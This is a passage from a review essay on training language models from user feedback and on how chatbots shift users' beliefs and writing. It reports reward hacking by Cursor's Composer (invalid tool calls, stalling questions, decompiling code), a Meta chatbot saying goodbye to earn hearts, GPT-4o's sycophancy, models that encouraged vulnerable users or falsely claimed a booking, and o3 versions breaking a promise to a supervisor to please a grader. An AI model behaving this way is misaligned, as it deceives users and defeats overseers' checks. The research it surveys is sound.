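Jin and colleagues had OpenAI's model o3 compare new replies with ChatGPT's original ones. The starting model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, won 32.5% of the comparisons. After training on user-guided rewrites, it won 52.0%, or 54.9% when it could also use a summary of the user. Ten people who each judged 50 replies preferred the two trained models to the starting model 73% and 74% of the time.

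Much of this gain didn't depend on what the users had said. When the model rewrote its replies without seeing the complaints, training on the results still raised its win rate from 32.5% to 46.3%, about 70% of the full gain to 52.0%. Removing the filter had a larger effect, shrinking the gain from user-guided rewrites from about 23 points to 2.5. The filter's reward model was trained on other people's preferences, so the method relied heavily on human judgments that developers had collected elsewhere.

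The experiment also differed from learning during live use. The training set was fixed, and Jin and colleagues leave a continually updated model to future work. To avoid training on OpenAI's output, they replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from Llama but kept the users' messages. A user's correction, such as "No, it's still shut", could therefore follow a reply that had already stated that the bridge was shut.

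They also report that average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, but the users in that experiment were simulated. The team took 10,000 wrong solutions to mathematics problems from a dataset in which people had marked each step as right or wrong, and software then produced comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". The outside information was real, but it came from annotators who had checked the mathematics, which chatbot users may be unable or unwilling to do.

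*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a simpler method. It compares the model's original behaviour with how the model would have behaved if it had already seen the user's next message, and trains the model toward the second behaviour. Training this way on WildChat conversations improved scores on standard tests without a reward model or preference labels, so a learned filter may not always be necessary.

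Even when the model understands a correction perfectly, it still has to determine how widely to apply it. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) notes that one message can support several changes, each under different conditions, or no lasting change. For example, "It's still shut" applies to everyone who asks about Tarn Mill until someone repairs the bridge, while "Shorter, please" may apply only to one walker or one answer.

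### Turning messages into scores

The same conversations can also train a reward model. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) sorted 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and found that 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. Jin and colleagues' figures imply that about 38% of follow-ups contained feedback. The results probably differ because Jin and colleagues counted clarifications as feedback.

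Peng and colleagues used a language model to label users' reactions on a scale from 1 (rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction) and dropped the unclear ones, which left 186,000 examples. Their reward model estimates the chance that a user's reaction $y$ to a reply would be above each level, and its score is the expected level:

$$R = 1 + P(y>1)+P(y>2)+P(y>3).$$

If those chances are 90%, 60% and 10%, the reply scores 2.6.

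On a hard test in which style and length can distract from the correct answer, Peng and colleagues' larger model chose correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models, some of them many times larger. They think their model did better because people complain about long answers that are wrong. On another standard test, it did worse than most of the other models. With the same amount of data, examples from ten times as many users produced a better reward model. Jin and colleagues also got better results from 1,268 users than from ten.

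Complaints can also be unjustified. A user may object when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request, and the objection then labels the refusal as a bad response. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 such labels, about 0.3% of the data. A smaller version of their reward model preferred the proper refusal in 90.4% of test cases with the corrections, but in only 28.5% without them. A few hundred similar complaints can therefore change how a model treats a whole class of requests.

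### A new version every five hours

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its coding model Composer on users' reactions to it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* in March 2026. Software records how users respond to the current version and converts billions of tokens of interaction into rewards. Cursor uses these rewards to train the model, runs tests to check that it hasn't got worse, and releases the new version to users. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the reactions are to the version being trained. This avoids the mismatch in Jin and colleagues' data.

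Cursor ran an A/B test that gave different groups of users different versions of Composer 1.5. The new version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The changes are small, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. But whether an edit stays in the code is better evidence than an immediate thumbs-up, because programmers have had time to run it.

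The loop also produced two cases of reward hacking. Cursor's software originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a low reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. Later, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of replies with edits would have kept falling if Cursor hadn't noticed and changed the reward.

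Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get work done and object when it goes badly, so each attempted hack becomes something like a bug report. Cursor's research lead, Federico Cassano, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell that an environment is fake, and tries tricks there that it doesn't use in production.

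Cursor's two examples don't support the argument well. Broken tool calls benefited the model because the software discarded examples containing them, so any annoyance they caused users didn't affect the reward. Cursor noticed the excessive questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code. The argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want, but reward hacking occurs where it doesn't.

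Meta ran a clearer test with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when people would respond to a message from the Meta AI chatbot with a heart, which they did for about one message in a thousand. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts that users actually gave. The team then trained three chatbots on this score and on rewards for helpfulness and safety, giving the score a different weight in each, and assigned each chatbot to a random group of users.

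| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often react to a friendly farewell with a heart, so the chatbot trained hardest to earn hearts began ending conversations for no reason. In one example, it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. The model had learned this behavior from real users' hearts, and the rate of hearts went up, so the feedback did not reveal the problem. Han and colleagues found it by reading the replies. They also report that the reward model was poor at telling factual from non-factual answers.

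The most visible change was a bubblier tone, with more exclamation marks. Yet when Jin and colleagues summarised the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users, 84.5% seemed to want serious, formal replies and only 4.9% casual or humorous ones. Both the users and the signals differ between the two cases. People send hearts only when they feel like it, and they do so disproportionately in conversations involving companionship and personal writing.

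Cursor's argument is more convincing for programming, where a bad answer often fails soon after the user accepts it. Even there, the model's developer has to look for cheating. While training Composer 2.5 on tasks with automatic tests, Cursor found that the model had decompiled Java code to reconstruct part of a program instead of solving the task as intended. Monitoring tools caught this, according to *Cursor's Composer 2.5 Brings Smarter, More Reliable AI Coding Agents*. The example supports the claim that a simulated score can hide cheating, but also shows that a developer can find it without users.

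A reward for a whole session also does little to correct individual mistakes. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* explains that one wrong tool call among hundreds hardly changes the final reward. To address this, Cursor inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model toward what it would have done with the hint. A user's written correction is likewise more specific about what went wrong than a thumbs-down.

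### Whether simulated users can replace real ones

Since experiments on real users are slow and can harm people, researchers often have a language model play the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people. The people and simulators all played customers asking the same AI agent for help with flights or shopping. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on a combined measure of how closely its behaviour and ratings matched those of people. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

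The simulators were easier to serve than people, and the agent completed up to 77.8% of the tasks with them, compared with 63.6% with people. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages as a simulator were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Simulators also gave more details at once and complained less. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's conversations higher than people did, especially for how human the agent seemed.

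Results also depend on the choice of user simulator. In Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues' *Lost in Simulation* (2026), switching simulators changed an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Simulators were worst at standing in for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so training on simulated users could leave those groups with a worse product.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how training an assistant with simulated users affects real users. They trained copies of a small assistant with different simulators and had 283 people compare the results on writing tasks. Training with an ordinary language model instructed to act like a user raised the assistant's score in simulated conversations from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But people preferred the trained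 assistant to the original only 51% of the time, no better than chance. When the simulator was a model they had fine-tuned on real WildChat messages, people preferred the resulting assistant 58% of the time.

Using a larger model for the role-playing simulator made no significant difference on a test built from real conversations, but using a larger model for the fine-tuned simulator did. This is probably because fine-tuning shows the simulator how people actually write, and a larger model learns more from it.

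The four fine-tuned simulators in Zhou and colleagues' study did badly, scoring between 47 and 67. They were small models, and Zhou and colleagues think they couldn't follow the complicated instructions for each customer's role. Suh and colleagues' writing tasks didn't depend as much on following such instructions. So fine-tuning on human messages can help, but a simulator that works for one kind of conversation may fail in another. A simulator also can't replace continued contact with people. Suh and colleagues' simulator learned from conversations that ended in May 2024, so it could not tell an assistant that a bridge had closed after that.

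### When users reward the wrong answer

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the release. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the ratings may not be the only cause.

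OpenAI's checks before the release had looked good. Its tests didn't measure sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company relied on the users' response. The A/B test was based partly on thumbs ratings. If users reward flattery, a model that learned flattery from such ratings will pass a test based on them, just as answers that share a verifier's bias will pass that verifier. Feedback after the full release helped OpenAI recognise the problem within days, which supports Cursor's argument, though by then the model had reached everyone.

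Researchers disagree about how far preference training causes sycophancy in general. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that the mixed findings come partly from how people measure it. A common test counts how often a model changes its answer after the user objects. That rate depends on both how strongly the objection moves the model and how firmly the model held its answer, and later training mostly changes the second. The same paper describes ELEPHANT, a 2025 benchmark on which 11 models sided with the user in 48% of moral conflicts, whichever side the user took. The benchmark's creators also found that preference datasets reward this kind of sycophancy.

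A model trained on user feedback can learn to flatter only the users who reward it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one test, the users wanted support for harmful plans, such as returning to drug use, but only 2% of them would reward a chatbot for encouraging this. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encourage them, while it gave everyone else sensible advice.

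In another test, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and failed, but users couldn't see the failure. They gave it bad ratings when it admitted failing, so it learned to say that it had made the booking. Williams and colleagues then used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The lying stopped, but the chatbot began to talk users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch. The harmful models often did no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

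Later work shows that feedback can mislead a model even when nobody is vulnerable and the software reads every reaction correctly. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran 127 simulations, some covering a full year, in which a small model worked on tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. When the model judged its own work, it improved at first and then declined. Kongsilp also built a separate judge that read only the user's request and reaction. An early version mistook "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" for full praise. A second version also counted it as success when users politely gave up, and three of its five runs collapsed.

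A third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. In one shopping task, users knew what the model had bought. For two weeks, four of five runs stayed close to a model trained on the true outcomes, but they then fell behind because clear verdicts were scarce. In a customer-service task, customers could see the conversation but not whether the agent had done what they asked. The judge interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

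Both studies used simulated users, which can be far more polite than people, so the 80% figure may be too high for real customers. But even an impolite person has no reason to complain about a failure they can't see. A walker wrongly told that the Tarn Mill bridge is open may thank the chatbot because they haven't set out for it yet.

### Learning to please the grader

Users' reactions usually reach a model as a score from some automatic grader, and a model might learn to pursue the score itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents about what different parties prefer. In one copy, the documents claimed that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred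 the opposite. In another copy, the preferences were the other way round. If $R$ is the rate at which the model uses style $f$, then

$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users don't}) - R(\text{users want } f,\ \text{grader doesn't}).$$

A positive gap means the model follows the grader. Højmark and colleagues found that, across 14 programming tests, later versions of the model sided with the grader over users more than earlier ones did. They used a form of this measure that handles very high and low rates better. The choices were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks, so siding with the grader didn't harm anyone.

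In a more serious test, what the grader rewarded conflicted with what OpenAI's leadership wanted. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed the tool to finish its task. When the documents described the grader as rewarding finished tasks and the leadership as wanting honesty, a late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time. When these descriptions were swapped, it did so 9% of the time. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time in the first case and 24% in the second.

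These were unreleased versions, and the grader in the documents checked code, so the results may not apply to a chatbot trained on ratings. But they do suggest a limit on what more feedback could achieve, because a model that follows the grader serves users only as far as the grader's score reflects what they want.

People also behave differently when they think they are training an AI. Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* describes an experiment by Lauren Treiman and colleagues at Washington University with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Participants who thought their choices would help train an AI were more likely to reject unfair offers, even though this cost them money. They wanted to teach the AI what is fair, and they kept up the habit later when no AI was involved.

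A user who knows that a chatbot learns from ratings may rate answers by what the chatbot ought to learn rather than by which answer they would otherwise choose. That could be an improvement on questions of values, such as whether a council should fix a bridge or pay for a school bus, but a drawback for a developer who wants to know what people ordinarily prefer. Jin and colleagues expect users to write more corrections, too, if they know that models learn from their words.

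### What a rating measures

A rating records how one person reacted to an answer at one moment, based on what that person could see. How well it indicates whether the answer is true depends on how many raters have checked. Suppose a chatbot's claim that a bridge is open has a 50% chance of being right, and one user in 20 has been there and rates the answer accordingly. The other 19 can't tell, and each has a 90% chance of pressing thumbs-up either way. One thumbs-up then raises the chance that the claim is right to only 51.4%, while one thumbs-down raises the chance that it is wrong to 60.4%. This fits OpenAI's remark that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

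With a thousand ratings, the developer could in principle tell a right answer from a wrong one, because about 90.5% of users would approve of the right answer and 85.5% of the wrong one. But the developer would have to know what approval rate to expect, and a friendlier tone might well add five points to a wrong answer's rating, enough to close the gap. And if the users who think they know about the bridge were persuaded by the chatbot, their ratings only reflect what it told them.

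Ratings also leave out most users and everyone else an answer affects. Meta AI's users gave a heart to only 0.1% of messages, and a missing heart could mean that the user was satisfied, was indifferent or had given up. Someone who later follows the walker's directions to a closed bridge never rates the chatbot's answer.

Human ratings are still needed when outcomes are checked automatically, because people notice things that the check misses. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks, the automatic check tested only whether the final database was correct. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of these people were probably mistaken, and the benchmark has known errors. But the check can't distinguish a completed task from a correct refusal, or record whether the customer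 would use the agent again.

A rating given later can reflect both the person's judgment and the outcome. Jackson and colleagues expect that as Cursor's agents take on longer jobs, feedback will become rarer but clearer, because users will be judging finished work. A chatbot could similarly ask walkers the next day whether they got across.

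## How models change what users believe and write

If a chatbot tells walkers that a bridge is shut, asking them the next day whether they got across provides new information only from those who went anyway. Those who stayed at home because of the chatbot's answer can only repeat it. When many people repeat the answer, they and later models can wrongly treat the repetition as independent confirmation.

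### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a walker sees two hikers on the far bank and puts the odds that the Tarn Mill bridge is open at 3 to 1 (75%). She mentions this in a chat, a later model trains on the conversation, and when she asks that model about the bridge, it also gives odds of 3 to 1. If she treats its answer as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds and gets 9 to 1 (90%). But the two hikers are still the only evidence, so the odds should stay at 3 to 1. Multiplying would be correct if the model had learned from somebody else who had looked at the bridge.

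Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, which *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes as treating agreement between two overlapping sources as independent corroboration. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists make it too. AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, partly because they treated the predictions as independent of their own information. They also gave the predictions too little weight, which works in the opposite direction. In the mathematical model of *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), people who double count sometimes decide better if they trust a weak AI less than its accuracy warrants, because this limits the harm from double counting.

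### A threshold for lock-in

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) worked out in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* what happens when a whole population double counts. They worry about lock-in, where a belief becomes dominant and hard to dislodge because people and models keep confirming it to each other.

In their model, one AI and $N-1$ people estimate a number, such as how many minutes the loop past Tarn Mill takes. Everyone makes a new, imperfect measurement in each round. The people don't talk to one another, but the AI learns all their beliefs and tells everyone its own. A belief consists of an estimate and a precision, which measures how sure its holder is. Combining independent estimates means adding their precisions, so if everyone's measurements are equally good,

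$$q^{\text{person}}_{t+1} = p_{t+1}+\lambda_2\,q^{\text{AI}}_t, \qquad q^{\text{AI}}_{t+1} = p_{t+1}+(N-1)\,\lambda_1\,q^{\text{person}}_t.$$

Here $p$ is the precision from one's own measurements, $q$ is the precision after adding what others believe, $\lambda_1$ is the AI's trust in each person, and $\lambda_2$ is each person's trust in the AI. A trust of 1 means using a stated precision unchanged, and a trust of 0.1 means dividing it by ten.

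When a belief passes from the people to the AI and back, its weight is multiplied by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. The table shows this factor for 100 people and one AI ($N = 101$), with equal trust in both directions.

| Trust | Factor per round trip | Factor after ten round trips | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.12 | Estimates approach the truth |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Estimates approach the truth, with too much confidence |
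| 0.11 | 1.21 | 6.7 | Estimates settle on a wrong value |

When $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$ is below the threshold of 1, old beliefs fade and the accumulating measurements determine the outcome. Old beliefs gain weight faster than new measurements arrive when it is above 1. With trust of 0.11, the measurements from the first 50 rounds keep more than 90% of the weight, however many rounds follow, and everyone becomes more and more certain.

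This result depends on the assumption that users treat the AI as an independent source, without discounting what it learned from them, and that the AI treats their beliefs as independent of its own earlier answers. If everyone counted each measurement only once, high trust would do no harm. Qiu and colleagues think the assumption describes current practice, because users tend to see chatbots as objective third parties and developers train on people's preferences as if no model had influenced those preferences.

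In the theorem, "wrong" means anything other than exactly right, so the error can be small. The errors of 100 independent people mostly cancel, and in the example with trust of 0.11, the final estimate would typically be off by only 2% or 3% of the usual error in a single measurement. Lock-in does more damage if the early measurements share a mistake, or if the truth changes. If a landslide made the loop half an hour longer in round 500, the walkers' new measurements would hardly change their estimates.

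It is also unclear how easily a real system would cross the threshold, even a chatbot with millions of users. Qiu and colleagues note that people's trust tends to shrink as a group grows. If an AI gave each user a weight of $1/(N-1)$, the number of users would cancel out, and lock-in would require $\lambda_2$ above 1, meaning that people would have to give the AI's belief more weight than its stated precision.

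The speed of retraining matters as well, according to Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*. In their model, each person makes just one observation at the start, then repeatedly averages the beliefs of friends and colleagues with the AI's output $a_t$. The AI updates by

$$a_{t+1} = \rho\,a_t + (1-\rho)\,m_t,$$

where $m_t$ is a weighted average of people's current beliefs and a small $\rho$ means fast retraining. Everyone eventually agrees, and the question is whether they agree on something close to the average of the original observations.

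When a majority and a minority each listen mostly to their own group, the majority's beliefs get too much weight even without AI. An AI that trains on a weighted average of people's beliefs and retrains quickly absorbs this distortion and feeds it back. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when retraining is too fast, no range of weights improves on having no AI across all the social networks they consider plausible. When retraining is slow enough, such a range exists. Giving the minority more weight helps when segregation is moderate but can backfire when it is high.

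### Simulated users and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop using opinions written in ordinary language. One hundred copies of GPT-4.1 Nano played people with opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. Another copy played an authority that read all the opinions and broadcast a combined view. The four topics were population decline, the US Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling, the quality of public debate since Donald Trump's first election, and Ruth Bader Ginsburg's refusal to retire from the court.

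Opinions converged on all four, ending near 0.1 or near 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 between two opposite positions. In the Ginsburg simulation, the agents started divided, with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9. Averaging alone would have left them near 0.5, so GPT-4.1 Nano's own tendencies presumably caused the shift. The agents had no evidence to consult apart from the authority, and their instructions specified how much to trust it. The simulation therefore shows a way lock-in could happen but can't show how likely people are to behave like this.

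The team analysed 837,989 WildChat conversations from 167,062 real users. Software extracted the concepts in people's messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Diversity was high if two concepts picked at random usually came from distant branches. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

Over about a year, the diversity of these value-laden concepts fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. The diversity of all concepts fell for both groups. The trend in the diversity of value-laden concepts turned downward each of the three times the site switched to a newer version of a model. Among the heaviest 1% of users, all six measures of diversity fell after such switches, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

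Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides its newer human data. What people type also doesn't always reflect what they believe. For example, someone who starts using a chatbot mainly to write sermons will mention a narrower range of moral concepts without having changed any opinion.

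### How small biases grow

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each for half a second, and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these 5,000 answers chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

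The network amplified the bias because the answers were noisy. A program trained to match as many labels as possible does best by choosing the more common label whenever it can't tell the cases apart. When Glickman and Sharot trained a network on random labels of which 53% were "more sad", it chose "more sad" every time. When they used accurate labels and changed 3% of them to "more sad", the network's bias was also 3%.

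Another 50 people then judged 300 sets. After each answer, they saw the network's answer and could change their own. Their first answers, given before they saw the network's answer to that set, were "more sad" 49.9% of the time before they started working with the network and an average of 56.3% of the time while they worked with it. The researchers repeated this with other groups, varying where the second opinion came from and what participants believed about it. The table shows how often people's first answer was "more sad".

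| Source of the second opinion | What participants believed | First block | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | Another person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| Another person | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |

When the second opinions came from people and participants knew it, the participants' bias did not grow. So both the AI's more consistent answers and its reputation contributed. Over one full turn of the loop, the bias rose from 3 points in the first group to 11 points by the end of the second group's session. But nobody trained another network on the second group's answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bias would have kept growing.

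In one experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going from left to right. One algorithm always overestimated, by 25 percentage points on average. After people worked with it, their own estimates were 2.7 points too high, compared with 0.6 before. Working with an accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although both had influenced them about equally.

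The last experiment used Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator, which produced a white man 85% of the time when asked for a financial manager. One hundred participants looked at six photographs of people of different races and sexes and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They did this before and after seeing Stable Diffusion's images of financial managers for a second and a half at a time. They chose a white man 32% of the time before seeing the images and 38% afterward, while a comparison group that saw abstract patterns showed no increase. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long any of these effects last.

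### Whether writing, ideas and speech become more alike

People also adopt wording and ideas from models, which affects later training even when nobody's beliefs change. If a thousand writers use the same suggestion, the thousand pages they write add little more variety to the training data than one page would.

*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a review that pooled earlier experiments, found that people with AI help produced ideas that were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse, a large effect. The estimate comes from only six comparisons with 1,017 participants. The most extreme result is from a study by Meincke and others, in which 94% of the toy designs that people made with AI overlapped in concept, while none of the unaided ones did, according to *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026).

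A larger experiment suggests that the effect depends on when people get the AI's help. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked 644 people for metaphors about things such as a boring class or a messy room. Some worked alone. Others first saw five metaphors from GPT-4o, which they could use, adapt or ignore. A third group wrote their own metaphor and then got GPT-4o's help explaining it. The table shows how similar the metaphors in each group were to one another, so lower numbers mean more variety.

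| | Native English speakers | Others |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggested metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI helped explain the writer's own | 0.426 | 0.409 |

The AI's suggestions made the metaphors more alike, while its help with explanations had no significant effect on the metaphors. But when Dong and Yakura compared the metaphors together with their explanations, the writing in both AI groups was more uniform than in the group without AI. The writers' style converged, though their ideas stayed varied. *How Did Writing Change At CHI* (2026) describes a similar finding by Sourati and others, who studied 880,000 texts and found that AI made writing more uniform but left the core content intact.

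AI suggestions can improve each writer's work even as they make the collection as a whole less varied, so individual writers have a reason to accept them. A panel of 351 people, who didn't know which metaphors involved AI, gave higher average ratings to metaphors by writers who had seen GPT-4o's suggestions. The improvement was mostly among the weaker metaphors, and the best ones gained little.

Models couldn't replace the missing variety. Dong and Yakura had GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-27B simulate every participant, using details such as age, education and first language. At standard settings, the best of the three produced about 75% as much diversity as people working alone. Raising the temperature helped only up to a point, after which 14% of GPT-4o mini's output was gibberish.

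Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found a similar difference between heavy and light users. They asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Essays by people who had the model write much of the text were very alike, and the share that took no side was 69% higher than among essays by people without AI. Essays by people who used it only for information or advice, or hardly at all, were about as varied as those written without it. But participants chose how much to use the model, so the heavy users may already have differed from the others.

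Even light editing can change content. The same team had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku edit 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students' own revisions had changed the essays slightly and in different directions, while all three models made larger changes in the same direction. One student had argued that the cars' advantages did not outweigh their drawbacks. Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. Training data that included the edited essay would attribute to the student an opinion the student didn't hold.

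Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) report the clearest contrary result in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*. More than 800 volunteers suggested unusual uses for objects such as a tyre after seeing examples. The examples came from earlier participants, from ChatGPT running GPT-3.5, or from both, and each new idea became an example for later participants in the same condition. When people saw many AI examples, their ideas became more varied, and the variety grew faster over time. The ideas were no more creative, and a few AI examples made no difference. One possible reason for the contrast with Dong and Yakura is that these participants saw AI ideas in passing, alongside human ones, and had no assistant offering to do the task for them.

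Speech may be changing too. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) describes an analysis of about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks. Words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common in these recordings after ChatGPT's release, though some speakers may have been reading scripts that a chatbot helped write. The paper also cites evidence that preference training causes the overuse. If so, the choices of a few raters have spread through a model into public speech, and transcripts of that speech can now enter training as human data.

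Most of these experiments used models that were old by late 2026. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* points out that such studies usually cover a single short session. They show that AI help can make a set of texts less varied within an hour, but they don't show whether people who use it for years run out of different things to say.

### The comparison with recommender systems

Recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos people see, raised similar fears earlier. Qiu and colleagues say that systematic reviews have reached no definite conclusion about whether these systems create echo chambers. They list randomised trials, observational studies and simulations that found such effects, as well as studies with opposing findings, and they cite one 2024 study of YouTube on both sides. A single analysis of chat logs is therefore unlikely to settle the question for chatbots.

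A recommender selects for each user separately, so the usual worry is that groups drift apart. Developers train a chatbot mostly on feedback from all its users together, which could instead draw everyone toward the same view. Personalising the chatbot would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. In the lock-in model, the threshold for one person with a personal AI is $\lambda_1\lambda_2 = 1$. To cross it, at least one of them would have to give the other's belief more weight than its stated precision warrants. That seems demanding, but a sycophantic chatbot that adopts its user's opinions with extra confidence might meet this condition.

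### What pushes the other way

In the lock-in model, people's own observations are the main safeguard, and they are enough as long as trust stays below the threshold. Some evidence suggests that people don't trust AI blindly. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study gave AI predictions too little weight, and Glickman and Sharot's participants kept their own answer about two-thirds of the time when the network disagreed with them about the faces. Over time, though, the participants' first answers drifted toward the network's, so rejecting an AI's advice case by case may not be enough to stay independent of it.

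Fact-checking should help for the same reason, since it brings in evidence from outside the loop. Qiu and colleagues name it as a force against lock-in but leave open how strong it is. A chatbot can also correct its users. In a 2024 study by Costello and others, which Qiu and colleagues cite, conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. This is the best evidence here for designing chatbots to challenge users, though a persuasive chatbot could also mislead them. In another experiment Qiu and colleagues cite, writing with an opinionated model shifted people's own views.

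Consulting several models would help users if the models disagreed, but they may be too similar. Abdulhai and colleagues tested models from three companies, and all three pushed essays in the same direction. The three models Dong and Yakura tested all produced less variety than people did. Models can also miss one another's mistakes. Yang, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Model Autophagy Analysis to Explicate Self-consumption within Human-AI Interactions*, had ChatGPT write deliberately poor answers. People could easily spot them, but other models sometimes rated them highly.

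Of the design changes, asking people for their own idea before showing them the AI's has the best experimental support, which comes from Dong and Yakura's work on metaphors. Labels may help less, since telling people which examples came from AI had no overall effect on diversity or creativity in Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment. Acemoglu and colleagues favour several local or specialised AI systems over a single global one, so that an error in one doesn't automatically spread to the others. They prove that this improves learning in their model, but they didn't test it on people.

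A more direct remedy is to train models not to count repeated evidence as new. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, gave two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, sets of reports labeled as either new observations or repetitions of earlier ones. With ordinary training on the correct probabilities, eight repetitions of old evidence shifted Qwen's belief by about 1.0 on the log-odds scale, enough to move it from 50% to 73%. The team then trained the model to keep its answer the same after a repetition and change it by the right amount after a new observation. This cut the shift to 0.09, and the results for Phi were similar. Both models still responded to new evidence.

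The method also reduced drift in a simulated loop where a more confident model prompted more people to repeat its claims. But it works only when someone has recorded where each report came from. Huang and colleagues treat finding those origins as a separate problem, and ordinary web pages and chat messages rarely state them.

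## Whether people keep supplying new knowledge

A developer who collects web pages can rarely tell from a page whether a person wrote it. Researchers therefore estimate the amount of machine-written text with AI detectors, programs that classify text using statistical differences between human and machine writing. Detectors often misclassify individual pages, but researchers can measure a detector's error rate and correct the estimated total.

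### How much of the web AI writes

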